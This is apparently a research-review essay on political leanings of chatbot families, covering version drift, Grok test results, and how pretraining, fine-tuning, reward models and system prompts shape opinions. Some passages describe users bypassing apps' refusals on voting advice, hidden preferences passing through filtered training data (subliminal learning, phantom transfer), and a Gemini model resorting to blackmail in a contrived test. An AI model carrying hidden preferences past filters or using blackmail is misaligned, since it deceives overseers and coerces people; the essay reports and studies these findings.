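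OpenAI is right about direct requests for voting advice. The Algorithms+Elections Project collected 576 answers to such requests from people's own ChatGPT accounts, and its judges found an outright recommendation in only two. But a refusal doesn't show that the underlying model has no preference. Parikh later used simple prompts to bypass both apps' restrictions, and their recommendations largely matched those from the API. Parikh argues that the same leanings could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which election issues matter most.

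Refusal rates are also a poor basis for a signature because they depend heavily on the request. Grok 4.7 almost always refused when it had a list of candidates and no search. But the older Grok 4.1 Fast refused only 6.7% of the time when voters described their own politics and asked for advice, the lowest rate of any model in *LLMs as voting advice machines*. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, at 91.7%.

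OpenAI's objection also applies only to its own app. Other companies build products on the API with their own system prompts, so their users may get the app's caution, the API's preference or something else.

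## Whether positions hold from one model version to the next

Developers replace their models every few months, so a family's signature has to persist from one release to the next. To test this, researchers need to compare several releases from each of several families, using the same questions, settings and scoring for all of them. Releases within a family must differ less from one another than from releases in other families.

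The opinions of different model families can also shift together, so a study that follows only one family can show that the family's opinions shifted, but not whether they became more or less distinctive.

### Successive GPT models

Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, put political statements to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using several prompts. They requested each model by a dated identifier, which specifies a fixed release rather than the developer's current version. Across 4,000 answers, the newer models leaned less to the left, although they still had progressive personality profiles. An earlier study, *“Turning right”?*, also found a rightward shift in over 3,000 runs of an adapted Political Compass Test, although newer versions of ChatGPT stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant.

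This shift may not be specific to OpenAI. For *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers were mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. They also became more hedged.

Hedging could account for some of the drift. If a new version takes the left-wing side less often and is otherwise neutral, its average score moves to the right even though it never takes a right-wing position.

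OpenAI's own evaluation, which uses about 500 prompts, also shows an improvement in its GPT-5 models. But it measures faults such as volunteering personal opinions or covering one side more fully, so a model could improve without changing which side it favours.

### Comparisons across families

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compares results from seven chatbots, tested around September 2025, with those the researcher David Rozado published in 2024. Brookings copied Rozado's prompt wording and gave the chatbots the Political Compass Test and a 16-question political quiz from Pew. It asked each question three times in new chats and kept the most common answer.

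Most of the mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered. Only Grok had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass, yet Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal". The most right-wing chatbot was Arya, from the conservative social media company Gab, but its three answers to each question differed on 42.5% of the questions. Keeping only the most frequent answer hides this instability.

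Refusals limited what Brookings could conclude about Google and Anthropic models. Google's Gemini consistently refused to answer, so the finding of little change is almost no evidence about its opinions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often, which made it harder to tell whether positions had changed between versions.

Bosnjakovic gave several releases from each developer the same fill-in-the-blank questions. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest model averages on four faults, each scored from 1 to 5. The three Claude models come from three generations. The last column, calculated from the published averages, leaves out the small Llama 3.1 8B.

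| Fault | Three Claude models | Three Llama models | Two larger Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to authority | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Deference on matters of knowledge | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| False balance | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Defensiveness about AI consciousness | 0.17 | 1.19 | 0.08 |

Most of the Llama spread again comes from the one small model. The two larger models are from different generations but are about as close to each other as the Claude models are. This suggests that a model's size can matter more than its generation. It doesn't show that Llama is as consistent as Claude, because two models will usually have a smaller spread than three.

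Bosnjakovic divided the standard deviation of the developers' averages by the typical standard deviation among one developer's models. A ratio above 1 means that developers differ from each other more than models from the same developer do. On most scales, the ratio was between 0.84 (false balance) and 2.09 (moral sycophancy), so the differences between families were larger than those within them for only some of the faults measured.

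Bosnjakovic also compared older and newer generations of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The newer model showed less of the fault being tested in 26 of 30 comparisons, many of them on forms of sycophancy. GPT-5, for example, did better than GPT-4.1 on seven of eight faults. Smaller updates had no such effect, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 on only four of eight. Because all four developers' models improved, their order could stay much the same. But these comparisons cover faults, and Bosnjakovic gives no similar breakdown for the opinion scales.

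In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and scored the answers on ten basic human values, such as achievement, tradition and security. Successive releases in a family had different profiles. GPT-3.5 Turbo's three strongest values were stimulation, self-direction and hedonism, while GPT-4o's were stimulation, universalism and achievement. The researchers therefore call the model version "essential metadata" for any study of values.

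Their figures also give some evidence that model families remain different across versions. The six GPT models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, all stayed between 0.95 and 1.14 from the average person's values, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 0.64 and 0.61 away. This distance alone isn't enough to identify a family, though, because DeepSeek and Kimi were about as far from the average person as GPT-4o was. The two Claude models also belong to the same generation, so they don't show whether Claude's values persist from one generation to the next.

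Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report that later model generations express a narrower range of values. This is doubtful for recent GPT models, because in their data the dispersion of answers rose from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5. The narrowing may appear mainly when newer models are compared with much older ones, such as GPT-2.

### Grok from 2024 to 2026

Repeated tests of Grok show how hard it is to trace a model family's positions across versions using separate studies. Rozado's 2024 study put early Grok left of centre, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*. A year later, Rozado's *New results of state of the art LLMs* found Grok 3 closer to the centre than other leading models.

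The New York Times found that more than half of Grok's answers moved right between May and July 2025 and about a third moved left, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). In *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, Promptfoo, a company that makes software for evaluating models, had Grok 4 agree or disagree with 2,500 political statements. Grok's average was moderately left-wing, at 0.655 on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), but 68% of its answers were at one extreme or the other.

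The table sets these results beside later ones and others from earlier sections.

| Version | Tested by | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Grok | Rozado | 11 political questionnaires | Left of centre |
| Grok 3 | Rozado | Four political questionnaires | Closer to the centre than other models |
| Grok, May to July 2025 | The New York Times | 41 survey questions | More answers moved right than left |
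| Grok 4 | Promptfoo | 2,500 statements | Left of centre, with many extreme answers |
| Grok, late summer 2025 | Westwood and colleagues | Ratings by American readers | Most left-leaning of the major models |
| Grok, about September 2025 | Brookings | Two political quizzes | Further right on one, "establishment liberal" on the other |
| Grok, early 2026 | Khetan and Khetan | Political role-plays | Slightly right of centre, but not significantly |
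| Grok 4.3 | The Washington Post | 30-word answers | More left-only than right-only answers |
| Grok 4.3 | Bruinsma and colleagues | Texts on Swedish proposals | More conservative than five other models |
| Grok 4.7 | Convovo | Choice of candidate, with web search | Republican in most races |

Read from top to bottom, the table seems to show Grok moving towards the centre, back to the left and then to the right. But Grok 4.3 leaned left in one test and looked clearly conservative in another. If a change of test can make that much difference to a single version, a difference between two versions on two tests could have the same cause:

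measured change = change in the model + change due to the test

To tell whether a model's positions have changed between versions, researchers need to give both versions the same test. Suppose Grok 4.7 scores 20 points further to the right on a new test than Grok 4.3 did on an old one. The model may have moved 20 points to the right, or it may have moved 5 points to the left if the new test gives scores 25 points further to the right. Researchers can't tell which happened from these two scores alone.

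The New York Times used the same 41 questions throughout its test of Grok. Its reporters recreated earlier behaviour by adding old system prompts to API requests, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Much of the measured change may therefore come from new system prompts rather than new training.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, 50 for each type of user. The user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked about abortion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 scored the replies from 0 (most opposed to legal abortion) to 10 (most in favour).

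When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with the user. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 no longer tended to agree with liberal users, for whom its answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still tended to agree with strong conservatives, for whom they averaged 0.83. It also took positions earlier in the conversation than Grok 3, which rarely took one before the user pressed a second time.

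A single bias score would have hidden most of this. With refusals counted as a neutral 5, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72. These averages were close because both versions refused often and Grok 3's answers to liberals and conservatives partly cancelled out. The comparison covers one subject and relies on one AI judge, but it shows that a family's average can stay nearly the same while its treatment of different users changes. Because it covers only Grok, it can't show whether Grok became more distinctive.

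### Updates under an unchanged name

A version name doesn't guarantee that the system behind it stays the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, and Mistral's chatbot. Twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026, Vasilyev used their consumer apps to have them score the long-term effects of 40 actions by recent US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5.

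All five setups rated the Obama administration's actions highest on average and the second Trump administration's lowest. Different models' scores for the same action on the same day typically differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. After 25 days, the Gemini and Claude setups' scores differed from their own earlier ones by only 0.46 to 0.62 points. Switching to another company's chatbot therefore changed the scores more than waiting 25 days did. The three Claude setups' scores were also closer to one another than to Gemini's or Mistral's, although two of those setups used the same model.

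During the month, Vasilyev found three changes that users could easily have missed:

- Mistral moved the account to a new interface and didn't state which model it used. The average size of the scores, ignoring their direction, fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Mistral's average distance from the other four setups fell by 40%.
- Claude Sonnet 5 usually reported that its knowledge ended in January 2026, but on six days it said August. On those days its comments were longer and it scored actions as zero about twice as often, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration.
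- Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Zero scores, normally at most 2.5% of the total, rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other. Vasilyev found no explanation.

The change at Mistral matters most for signatures because much of what had set its scores apart disappeared from one day to the next. A researcher who tested Opus 5 only during its unusual week would have described a more cautious model than the one most users had that month.

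Longer records contain similar jumps. Cen and colleagues (2025) queried 12 models almost daily for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*. Vasilyev's summary of their results describes gradual drift and sudden steps, some of which didn't match any known update. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating abortion medication in 2025, then returned to its usual rate a week later. OpenAI may have decided to change how the model responded, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

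### Continuous records and retired models

Testing a chatbot continuously can show when its positions changed, which two tests a year apart can't. TrackingAI, a website run by Maxim Lott, gives chatbots the Political Compass Test every day with the same prompt. A jump in one chatbot's score suggests an update, while a jump in every chatbot's score on the same day might indicate a fault in the test.

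If a chatbot refuses a question ten times, the site marks the refusal but scores the chatbot on the last answer it gave, so a chatbot that stopped answering altogether would appear to keep its old position indefinitely. The site's record depends on one prompt and one questionnaire, so it can't show whether a jump would appear in ordinary writing. It also can't show whether the developer changed the model, its instructions or a filter.

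Researchers can add a better questionnaire to such a record if they give both the old and the new one to the same models for a while. The overlap shows how much of a later change comes from the questionnaire. They have to do this before the models are retired.

Once a model is no longer available to query, saved answers are the only evidence of its positions. Timoneda could compare Grok 3, which is no longer available, with Grok 4.3 only because the February conversations had been saved. Other researchers can score those conversations again with a different judge, but they can't find out what Grok 3 would have written about the Swedish proposals.

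## Where the positions come from in training

Two models can take different positions because their developers used different pretraining text, post-training or instructions. To find out which of these matters, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed. They can rarely do this with leading commercial models, so most controlled experiments use small models that anyone can download.

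### Pretraining text

A base model should be more likely to take a side if most of its training text takes that side. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested this on two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They continued pretraining the models on six text collections of similar size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news sites, and the same three categories from Reddit. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test.

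Training on left-wing text generally moved the models to the left, and training on right-wing text generally moved them to the right. After training on left-wing Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03, on a scale from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). Most shifts were much smaller. For example, news articles changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64 points. These models are long obsolete, but the experiment showed that ordinary partisan text can move a model's opinions.

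Waight and colleagues ran a more recent version with Llama 2 13B, a model whose training data included little Chinese text. They trained each copy of the model on one of three kinds of Chinese document: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. Every copy then received the same English-language post-training.

All three kinds of text made the model's Chinese answers about China's government more favourable, the scripted articles most of all. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on random web pages answered yes and the copy trained on scripted news answered no. The second set of articles covered similar events, so the extra effect of the scripted ones probably comes from how they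 describe those events.

State-scripted and state-curated news is common in real training data. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large open dataset, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with such news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of them by blocking those sites. In Uyghur, state media makes up as much as 17.8% of all web data, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

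Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation. They gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases, and the models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases correctly. Newer models complete them substantially more often, according to Messing's update on solomonmg, although they may just be better at memorising text in general.

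State media in the training data can help explain why a model's answers about China change with the language of the prompt. It is less helpful in explaining why two American model families differ, because both developers can collect the same web pages.

### The politics of a whole training set

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political content of training data directly. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because the training data for these models is published and overlaps as little as possible. Two language models then classified large samples of English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

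| Data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main web data | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, filtered data | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2 | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, example answers | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
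| OLMo 3, preference pairs | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

In every dataset, well over 90% of the documents were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in validation tests. A count of news outlets by known leaning, which doesn't depend on the classifier, showed an imbalance in the same direction in three of the four pretraining datasets.

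Ceron and colleagues also compared the data with the models' opinions in eight policy areas, including migration, welfare and the environment. They scored each dataset on each area as:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

The models' stances were measured with 239 policy statements, each put to a model 2,160 times in different wordings. The correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88. It was weakest for Pythia, at 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

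A correlation of 0.88 is limited evidence that the models got their opinions from their data, because each correlation rests on only eight policy areas and the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at an average of 0.96. A model's opinions would therefore match another developer's data almost as well as its own training data. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not proof of cause.

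The similarity between the datasets may be the more important result. Developers who independently collect and filter web text end up with much the same balance of opinion, which would help explain why their models lean the same way. But the datasets differ in how strongly they favour a side, especially on foreign policy and free-market economics, so pretraining could also produce some differences between families.

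### Base models and tuned models

Comparing a base model with its tuned version should show what post-training adds. Sakhawat and colleagues did this in their audit, but only for two sizes of Llama 3, because few companies offer access to base models in the form the audit required. They counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, since base models often don't answer in the requested format.

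| Scale | 8B, base | 8B, tuned | 70B, base | 70B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass, economic (negative is left) | −0.62 | −0.99 | −0.49 | −4.24 |
| Political Compass, social (negative is libertarian) | −4.62 | −1.33 | −4.31 | −2.72 |
| SapplyValues, progressive (positive is progressive) | 0.00 | 2.19 | −3.12 | 2.81 |

Tuning moved both models to the left on economics and made them more progressive on SapplyValues. But it made them less libertarian on the Political Compass, which is odd because the more progressive of the 26 models tended to be more libertarian.

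The base models' scores may reflect an answering habit, which distorts the Political Compass's social score much more than its economic one. Both base models scored close to zero on economics and far from zero on the social axis, which is the pattern such a habit would produce. If the habit explains these scores, part of the apparent change in opinion is the tuned model starting to respond to the content of the statements. Sakhawat and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and it covers only one developer's post-training.

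### Example answers

In supervised fine-tuning, usually the first step of post-training, a model learns to imitate example answers. The best controlled evidence on how this affects opinions comes from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 base models each on two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot) and Alpaca (machine-written tasks and answers). At regular points during training, they asked the models 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, across 11 subjects. GPT-4o then sorted the answers into support, neutral and oppose.

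The same base model developed different stances depending on the dataset. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. The models largely reproduced the balance of the examples, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

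Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, so a developer can accidentally change how a model responds to political subjects just by choosing examples that make it generally helpful. However, "supportive" here means in favour of whatever the subject is, so some of Alpaca's effect may be a habit of agreeing rather than a political lean.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* tested pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only supervised fine-tuning. They closely resembled the finished products on tests of refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks, which suggests that later training changes Gemini's behaviour less than one might expect. The tests didn't cover political opinions, and the researchers warn against assuming the same of other model families.

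### Preference training

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a model on pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model has preferred. Many methods assume that each answer has a reward, and that the difference between two rewards determines how likely the first answer is to win:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1, A wins about 73% of the time. If both answers support immigration and this adds 1 to each reward, the rewards become 3 and 2, but A still wins about 73% of the time. Training on such a pair can teach a model to write more clearly or politely, but it teaches the model almost nothing about which side to take.

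Bhatia and colleagues found that two widely used preference datasets consist mostly of pairs that differ more in style than in stance. Training on them changed the models' stances little, though the effect was larger on climate change than on abortion. No stance on abortion shifted by more than 13 points in the results for one of the datasets, but one method raised the supportive share on climate change by 27 points.

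The researchers then built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for and one against a position, and trained a Llama model to prefer one side. The effect depended heavily on the training method. When the preferred answers supported immigration, a method called DPO raised the model's support by 53 points and another, SimPO, raised it by 15. PPO, an older method that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, had almost no effect at its standard setting. Two developers could therefore train on the same preference data and get models with different opinions.

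These were small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. Leading developers collect their own preference data, and outsiders can't check whether the paired answers in it differ in political stance.

### Reward models that lean left

Some developers first train a separate reward model on the preferred and rejected answers, then use its scores to train the chatbot. A political lean in the reward model could pass into any chatbot trained with it. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. Three publicly available reward models scored the left-wing statements higher on average.

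People's political preferences could have caused reward models to favor left-wing statements, so Fulay and colleagues trained new ones on four datasets of true and false statements about subjects such as science and everyday knowledge. They used three sizes of Pythia and removed the few political examples they found in the data. The models still scored left-wing statements higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strongest on subjects such as climate, energy and trade unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

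The lean might arise because true statements and left-wing statements share a style, for example if both use fewer negatives. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. Its results matched the lean for only one of the four datasets, so style doesn't explain most of the lean.

Alternatively, more of the left-wing statements may have been accurate, or GPT-3.5 may have written them more convincingly. Pythia may also have leaned left before the truthfulness training. Ceron and colleagues later found that, of the four pretraining datasets, Pythia's had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. A useful control would be to reward false statements instead of true ones. If the models still leaned left, truthfulness wouldn't be the cause.

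A reward model with a political lean doesn't necessarily produce a chatbot that leans as far. When Bhatia and colleagues used ordinary reward models with PPO, support rose by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. Climate was also one of the subjects on which Fulay and colleagues' public reward models leaned furthest left. This is consistent with some of the reward model's lean carrying over to the chatbot, but three subjects and one small model are weak evidence.

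### Written principles

A model specification affects a model only if the developer turns it into training examples or scores. In one method, constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and the developer trains it on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and these comparisons replace some of the human ratings. The training therefore depends partly on how another model interprets the principles.

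Zhang and colleagues used their value conflicts to look for places where such a document gives too little guidance. They had three models from different developers judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification. All five answers passed on 76% of a random sample of the conflicts, but on only 18% of the conflicts that divided the OpenAI models most. The share on which all five failed was 1.1% in the random sample and 5.1% in the divisive set. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these cases to principles that contradict each other or allow several readings. In other cases, very different answers all passed, so the document didn't determine which was better.

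One argument is that unclear principles lead to inconsistent training signals, which leave a model more room to follow other tendencies. This explains why models trained on the same specification can disagree, but it doesn't by itself explain why models from the same developer would resemble each other. Those models would also have to share something else that settles the unclear cases in the same way.

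The model that grades answers during training is a plausible source of these positions. In the compliance test, any two of the three judges agreed only about 70% of the time when given the same specification and the same answers. A developer that always uses its own models as graders could pass on their interpretation of the specification to each new release. Researchers could test this by training copies of one base model on the same specification with graders from different developers. Zhang and colleagues compared only finished models, so their evidence about the cause is indirect.

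### Changes to Grok's instructions

System prompts are the easiest influence to test, because researchers can replace one without retraining the model. In the best-known real case of such influence, Grok began in May 2025 to mention claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. As Waight and colleagues note, its developer, xAI, acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a specific political topic. The company called the change unauthorised and began to publish Grok's system prompts.

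In July 2025, xAI added an instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed the instruction within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

The New York Times's 41-question test gives some idea of the effect of that year's changes. The reporters used old system prompts to recreate Grok's earlier behaviour. If the underlying model was the same throughout, the overall move to the right must have come from the prompts, apart from random variation between answers. But about a third of the answers moved left, which suggests that a few sentences of instruction don't move every opinion in the intended direction.

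### Training on another model's answers

Developers increasingly train one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. The student can pick up the opinions in those answers. It can also pick up preferences of the teacher that don't appear in the answers, an effect called subliminal learning.

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

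1. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers.
3. They trained a student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often chose the cat. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher's preference transfers only if both models start from the same base model. In that case, adjusting the student to imitate any of the teacher's output also moves its internal weights towards the teacher's, so the student acquires the preference too. In a student that starts with different weights, the same adjustment has no particular connection to a preference for cats.

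Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on to the model. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a Qwen model learned to prefer wolves under a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. With that prompt, up to 98% of its answers about animals mentioned wolves, but with Qwen's default prompt only about 1% did.

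Part of their conclusion now looks too strong. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each size of LoRA add-on. After training on 25,800 number sequences, the student with the smallest add-on chose the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. But training all the weights also passed on the preference when there were enough different examples. Developers train on very large datasets, so they can't rule out the effect just because they don't use LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

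Subliminal learning is more likely to pass a preference between models in the same family than between models from different companies. Preferences can still pass between different companies' models when the training data consist of ordinary prose. In an effect known as phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden preference answers everyday requests, and filters remove every answer that mentions the subject of that preference. The remaining answers can still pass the preference on, for example between Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT models.

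In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) analysed datasets biased towards subjects such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism and Ronald Reagan, and found traces of the preference in the wording. In GPT-4.1's filtered pro-UK answers, the average wording was unusually close to words like "telly" and "bloke". Jürß and Liò could often identify the subject from the whole dataset, though not from any single answer. This was much harder when they didn't know which model had written the answers.

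### A teacher from the same family

An experiment with Gemini is closer to how developers train models. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, researchers trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data. Between runs, they changed only which model had written the answers. The answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Chinese models (Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1) and the models that had written OLMo's original answers.

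Two of Gemini's peculiarities, doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test, appeared mainly when the teacher was also a Gemini model. A third, expressing distress after repeated criticism, didn't depend much on the teacher. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro start from different weights, so the researchers consider subliminal learning an unlikely explanation.

About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's largely removed the doubts about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The other answers apparently contained enough of Gemini's general manner to bring the doubts back.

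If models pass on opinions in the same way, a developer that uses its current model to write training data for the next one could preserve a signature unintentionally. Deleting the political examples might not remove an opinion. Nobody has yet run this experiment with a political questionnaire.

Chatbots sometimes call themselves by another model's name, which may mean they were trained on that model's output. When asked questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, about 60% of 190 models gave a name other than their own at least once, although the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. Some models consistently gave the same wrong name. For example, when Kimi K2.5 misidentified itself, it almost always said it was Claude.

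Kimi may call itself Claude because it was trained on Claude's answers, or because it was trained on web pages that contain conversations with Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes said, when answering in Chinese, that it was ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Using another model's name is also poor evidence that a model got its opinions from that other model. In the comparison of 106 models' values, Kimi's distance from the average person was closer to GPT-4o's than to Claude's.

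### Shared data and separate post-training

Pretraining on similar web text may give model families a common lean, while differences in how developers then post-train and instruct them may set the families apart.

The second part has better experimental support. Bhatia and colleagues trained base models from two families on the same two datasets, and the models' stances depended more on the dataset than on the family. The biggest change was in how often the models stayed neutral, which is also one of the clearest differences between commercial families on political questions. The experiments with Grok's prompts and Gemini's teachers also support this, although the Gemini one didn't measure opinions.

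Adding partisan text to a model's training can clearly shift its opinions. But the evidence that the mix of opinion on the web produced the lean of today's chatbots is mostly correlational, and no experiment has shown it. Testing this properly would mean pretraining a large model several times on different mixtures of text, which Waight and colleagues describe as prohibitively expensive.

Post-training could also have produced some of the common lean. In Ceron and colleagues' data, the example answers used to tune OLMo were far more lopsided than the web text it was trained on. OpenAI's early base model matched the opinions of liberals and very conservative Americans about equally well, while a later tuned model matched liberals better. Developers may also use the same public datasets or train on the output of one another's chatbots, which would spread a lean from one model family to another.

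Pretraining data could cause some of the differences between model families. A developer that collects more Chinese text will include more Chinese state media, which may influence its models' opinions even when they answer in English.

Researchers could separate the influence of the base model from that of the post-training data by training developer A's base model on developer B's post-training data, and vice versa. They would then ask all the models the same political questions. If the answers followed the post-training data, that data would be the source of the difference between families. Google DeepMind has already done half of this by training Gemini's base model on OLMo's post-training data, and could add political questions to the same test. For Claude, GPT and Grok, only the developers have both the base models and the post-training data.

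## Whether a stable lean is an undisclosed editorial stance

Critics on both sides of American politics treat chatbots' leans as hidden editorial policy, but they blame different people. In a speech on 1 December 2026, US Vice President JD Vance said that the creators of almost every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", are extremely secular and extremely progressive. Without accountability, he said, "they will embed their worldview into every search, every chat" (webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). Four days later, Molloy objected in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (2026) that Musk, whose company develops Grok, is the one person "who's been caught doing it".

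Conservatives have good evidence of a left lean, since most leading models show one on most tests and readers from both parties have noticed it. They don't need to prove that anyone planned it, because a company that knows its product favours one side is responsible for continuing to sell it unchanged.

Vance's claim about the creators' own beliefs is weaker, since models from many developers share the lean, as does much of the web text they train on. His one example was that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender. A single incident can't show a systematic lean, and if this one happened as he described, a rule about privacy or profiling could have caused it.

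Grok's critics have better evidence of intent, because people at its developer wrote the instructions that changed its political answers in 2025. A statistical lean can arise without anyone deciding on it. Vance's question about these machines, "who do they answer to?", applies to Musk as much as to anyone else. But the instructions don't prove a lasting conservative lean, and Grok 4.3 gave more left-only than right-only answers in The Washington Post's test.

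### Four premises and four cases

An editorial stance is a systematic preference among contested positions for which the publisher or developer is responsible. To show that a chatbot has an undisclosed one, a critic has to establish four premises:

1. The lean is systematic.
2. The developer chose it, or knew about it and kept it.
3. The developer doesn't tell users about it.
4. It can affect users.

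How many of these hold depends on how the lean arose.

| Case | Systematic | Chosen or knowingly kept | Hidden from users | Can affect users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental lean from training data | Yes, if it recurs across prompts | Not until the developer finds out | Yes | Yes |
| Lean that the developer measures and leaves in place | Yes | Yes, if the developer could have reduced it | Depends on what the developer publishes | Yes |
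| Lean that the developer instructs | As far as the model follows the instruction | Yes | Depends on whether the instruction is public | Yes |
| Policy of refusing or giving both sides | Yes, though it may favour neither side | Yes | Partly, if only the general policy is public | Yes, through the arguments that users do or don't see |

An accidental lean at a leading company soon stops being accidental, because the company learns of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias, and they must know by now that outside researchers have published results showing a left lean. They may still be unaware of narrower leans, such as a position on Swedish immigration policy.

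Once a developer knows about a lean, its responsibility depends on what it could do about the lean. In Westwood and colleagues' study, a short instruction made models look less slanted to American readers, so reducing a lean can take little effort. Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the study, suggests in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could measure how users perceive their models and adjust them. A developer that did this would risk also toning down answers that look partisan only because the evidence favours one side. Leaving those answers alone isn't an editorial stance in the sense used here, because the position isn't really contested.

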